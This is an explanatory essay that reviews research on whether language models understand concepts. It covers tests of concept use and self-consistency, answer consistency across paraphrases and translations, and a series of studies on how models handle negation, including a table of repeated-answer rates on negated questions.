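If everyone who takes a ten-question test on haikus either knows the rule and answers every question correctly or gets all ten wrong, then one wrong answer means the other nine are wrong too. But if a model has an independent 10% chance of getting each question wrong, we should expect only 0.9 errors among the other nine, even after seeing one wrong answer. So anyone who rejects a model's exam score because models aren't like people should be equally reluctant to treat one silly mistake as a sign of a general lack of understanding.

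Failing many direct tests of using a concept is still evidence of a gap in a model's understanding, whatever its misunderstandings look like. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the task demands, and a correct definition doesn't show that the model can meet those other demands. For example, writing a sonnet in iambic pentameter is harder than describing one, for people as well, and rhyme and metre depend on sounds, which text represents poorly. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that people might fail these tasks too with examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make, rather than with human scores.

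Another test checked whether models contradict themselves by having each one produce an example or non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, but the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing questions. Those failures may reflect a stable misunderstanding or a disagreement with the people who marked its answers, but apparently not incoherence.

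A final, automated test asked each model to write and answer new questions related to an exam question it had got right, and then to grade the answers. Across models, the procedure counted 31% of the grades as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound, since a model can also fail to notice its own mistakes. But not every mistake the procedure catches comes from misunderstanding a concept. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong, which could be a slip in counting generations.

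### The same question in other words

A system that understands that two questions mean the same thing should give them the same answer. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 does this by having it answer questions and its own paraphrases or translations of them. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by wrongly naming Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

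The control was to ask the original question twice in identical words. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when the wording stayed the same, but 61.5% of the time when it answered its own paraphrase. Asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli for the original wording and Karin Dedler for the paraphrase.

Bad translation explains little of the inconsistency. Native speakers judged the translated instructions largely correct. On standard benchmarks, keeping only the best translations changed consistency by less than three percentage points.

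Ohmer and colleagues also argue that the high score with identical wording shows that GPT-3.5 wasn't just undecided between answers. Their temperature setting of 0.2 makes this less certain, because it raises the ratio between two probabilities to the fifth power. A mild preference of 64% to 36% between two names then becomes about 95% to 5%, and two replies agree 90% of the time. A small change in wording could easily reverse such a mild preference. GPT-3.5 got fewer than 38% of the downhill questions right, so it may often have been guessing.

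The instructions caused some of the inconsistency too. In one benchmark, GPT-3.5 had to judge whether a sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Translating only the test sentences into German left 88.5% of its answers unchanged, while translating only the instructions left 57.9% unchanged. The model was apparently much less consistent about what the labels required than about the sentences it was labelling.

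Newer models' accuracy still depends on linguistic form. GPT-4o did much worse on Moskvina and colleagues' comprehension questions in Japanese than in Spanish. In English, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix such as "un-" or as the word "not".

### The dispute over "not"

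Negation is a good test of understanding because one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving its topic unchanged. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze, and separately Ettinger, found that negation had little effect on the predictions of BERT and similar models. The models tended to complete both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly". Most researchers took this as a sign that the models didn't understand negation.

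Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) replied in *Context Matters* that the models lacked context, not an understanding of "not". Someone watching ostriches might well say "Birds cannot fly", and the sentence also turns up in quizzes and jokes. Hardly anyone writes that birds cannot breastfeed, although it's true. So "fly" may be a sensible prediction of what people write after "Birds cannot". The impossible sentences have the same problem.

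They therefore added a short context, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to …", where repeating "draw" would now be a clear mistake. To make this mistake more likely, they used the verb to which the model gave the highest probability for a printer called Jessica who likes to do something. They also tried less probable verbs. In the positive versions, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so "draw" is a good answer.

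Gubelmann and Handschuh also worded the sentences so that copying would favour the wrong result. The negative versions overlapped more with the words just before the gap, so a model that copied familiar sequences would repeat the verb more often when it shouldn't. They describe the overall results as "much more optimistic" than those of earlier studies.

According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Truong and colleagues (2023) found that larger GPT-style models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only training on instructions reduced the problem.

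Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found evidence both for and against understanding. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …" and its positive version. The models chose the better of two answers 92% to 97% of the time on the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the time on the negative ones, where guessing would score 50%. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction.

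For example, "bird" might be 50 times as probable as "fish" after "An animal that can fly is a", and still five times as probable after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The model still prefers the wrong answer, but the negation had an effect. This measure can overstate the model's sensitivity to negation, because anything that made the model less sure of "bird" would count.

Evidence from inside the models is more convincing. When a prompt mentioned something that is "not a gas", parts of the network's middle layers raised the probability of "solid", but attention in later layers pushed the answer back towards words associated with gas. Switching off that late attention raised accuracy on negative prompts to 64–69%. These figures are probably a little high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same questions they used to measure accuracy. About a third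 of the answers were still wrong, so late attention alone can't explain the models' errors.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. Their questions include "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer. They counted only cases in which the model had answered the positive question correctly. Apart from the negation, the two questions make nearly the same demands.

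| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The failure appears in questions from six benchmarks and with four ways of expressing negation, including "never" and "by no means". When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, which was not true of the earlier models that Truong and colleagues tested.

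Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection is still somewhat convincing. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a reader might mistake "not" for a typo. Yoon and colleagues screened the questions for grammar and ambiguity, but their comparison includes no human scores.

The pattern of errors doesn't fit the typing-error explanation very well, though. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, and when it was the answer they tended to give to negated questions anyway. Yoon and colleagues infer that the models lower the probability of the original answer and raise that of a favourite alternative, without reliably checking what the question excludes. This works unless the original answer is too probable to begin with or is itself the favourite.

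In a test of this idea on Gemma 3 12B, negation caused changes inside the network even when the model failed, but they were weaker than when it succeeded. Strengthening these changes in selected neurons reduced the rate of repeated answers in the failures from 100% to 58.6%. The dispute of 2020 to 2022 was over whether models ignore "not" or understand it. On this evidence, models process the word but often too weakly to change the answer.

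If understanding a word means being able to use its meaning, this failure counts against the models tested. Their grasp of "not" is unreliable, at least in short questions like these. The failure doesn't count against language models in general, because neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is the strongest model of late 2026, and further training can remove much of the problem. Yoon and colleagues used questions from one benchmark to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its most confident answers more strongly. On the other five benchmarks, the share of answers it changed when a question was negated rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with almost no loss in its general abilities.
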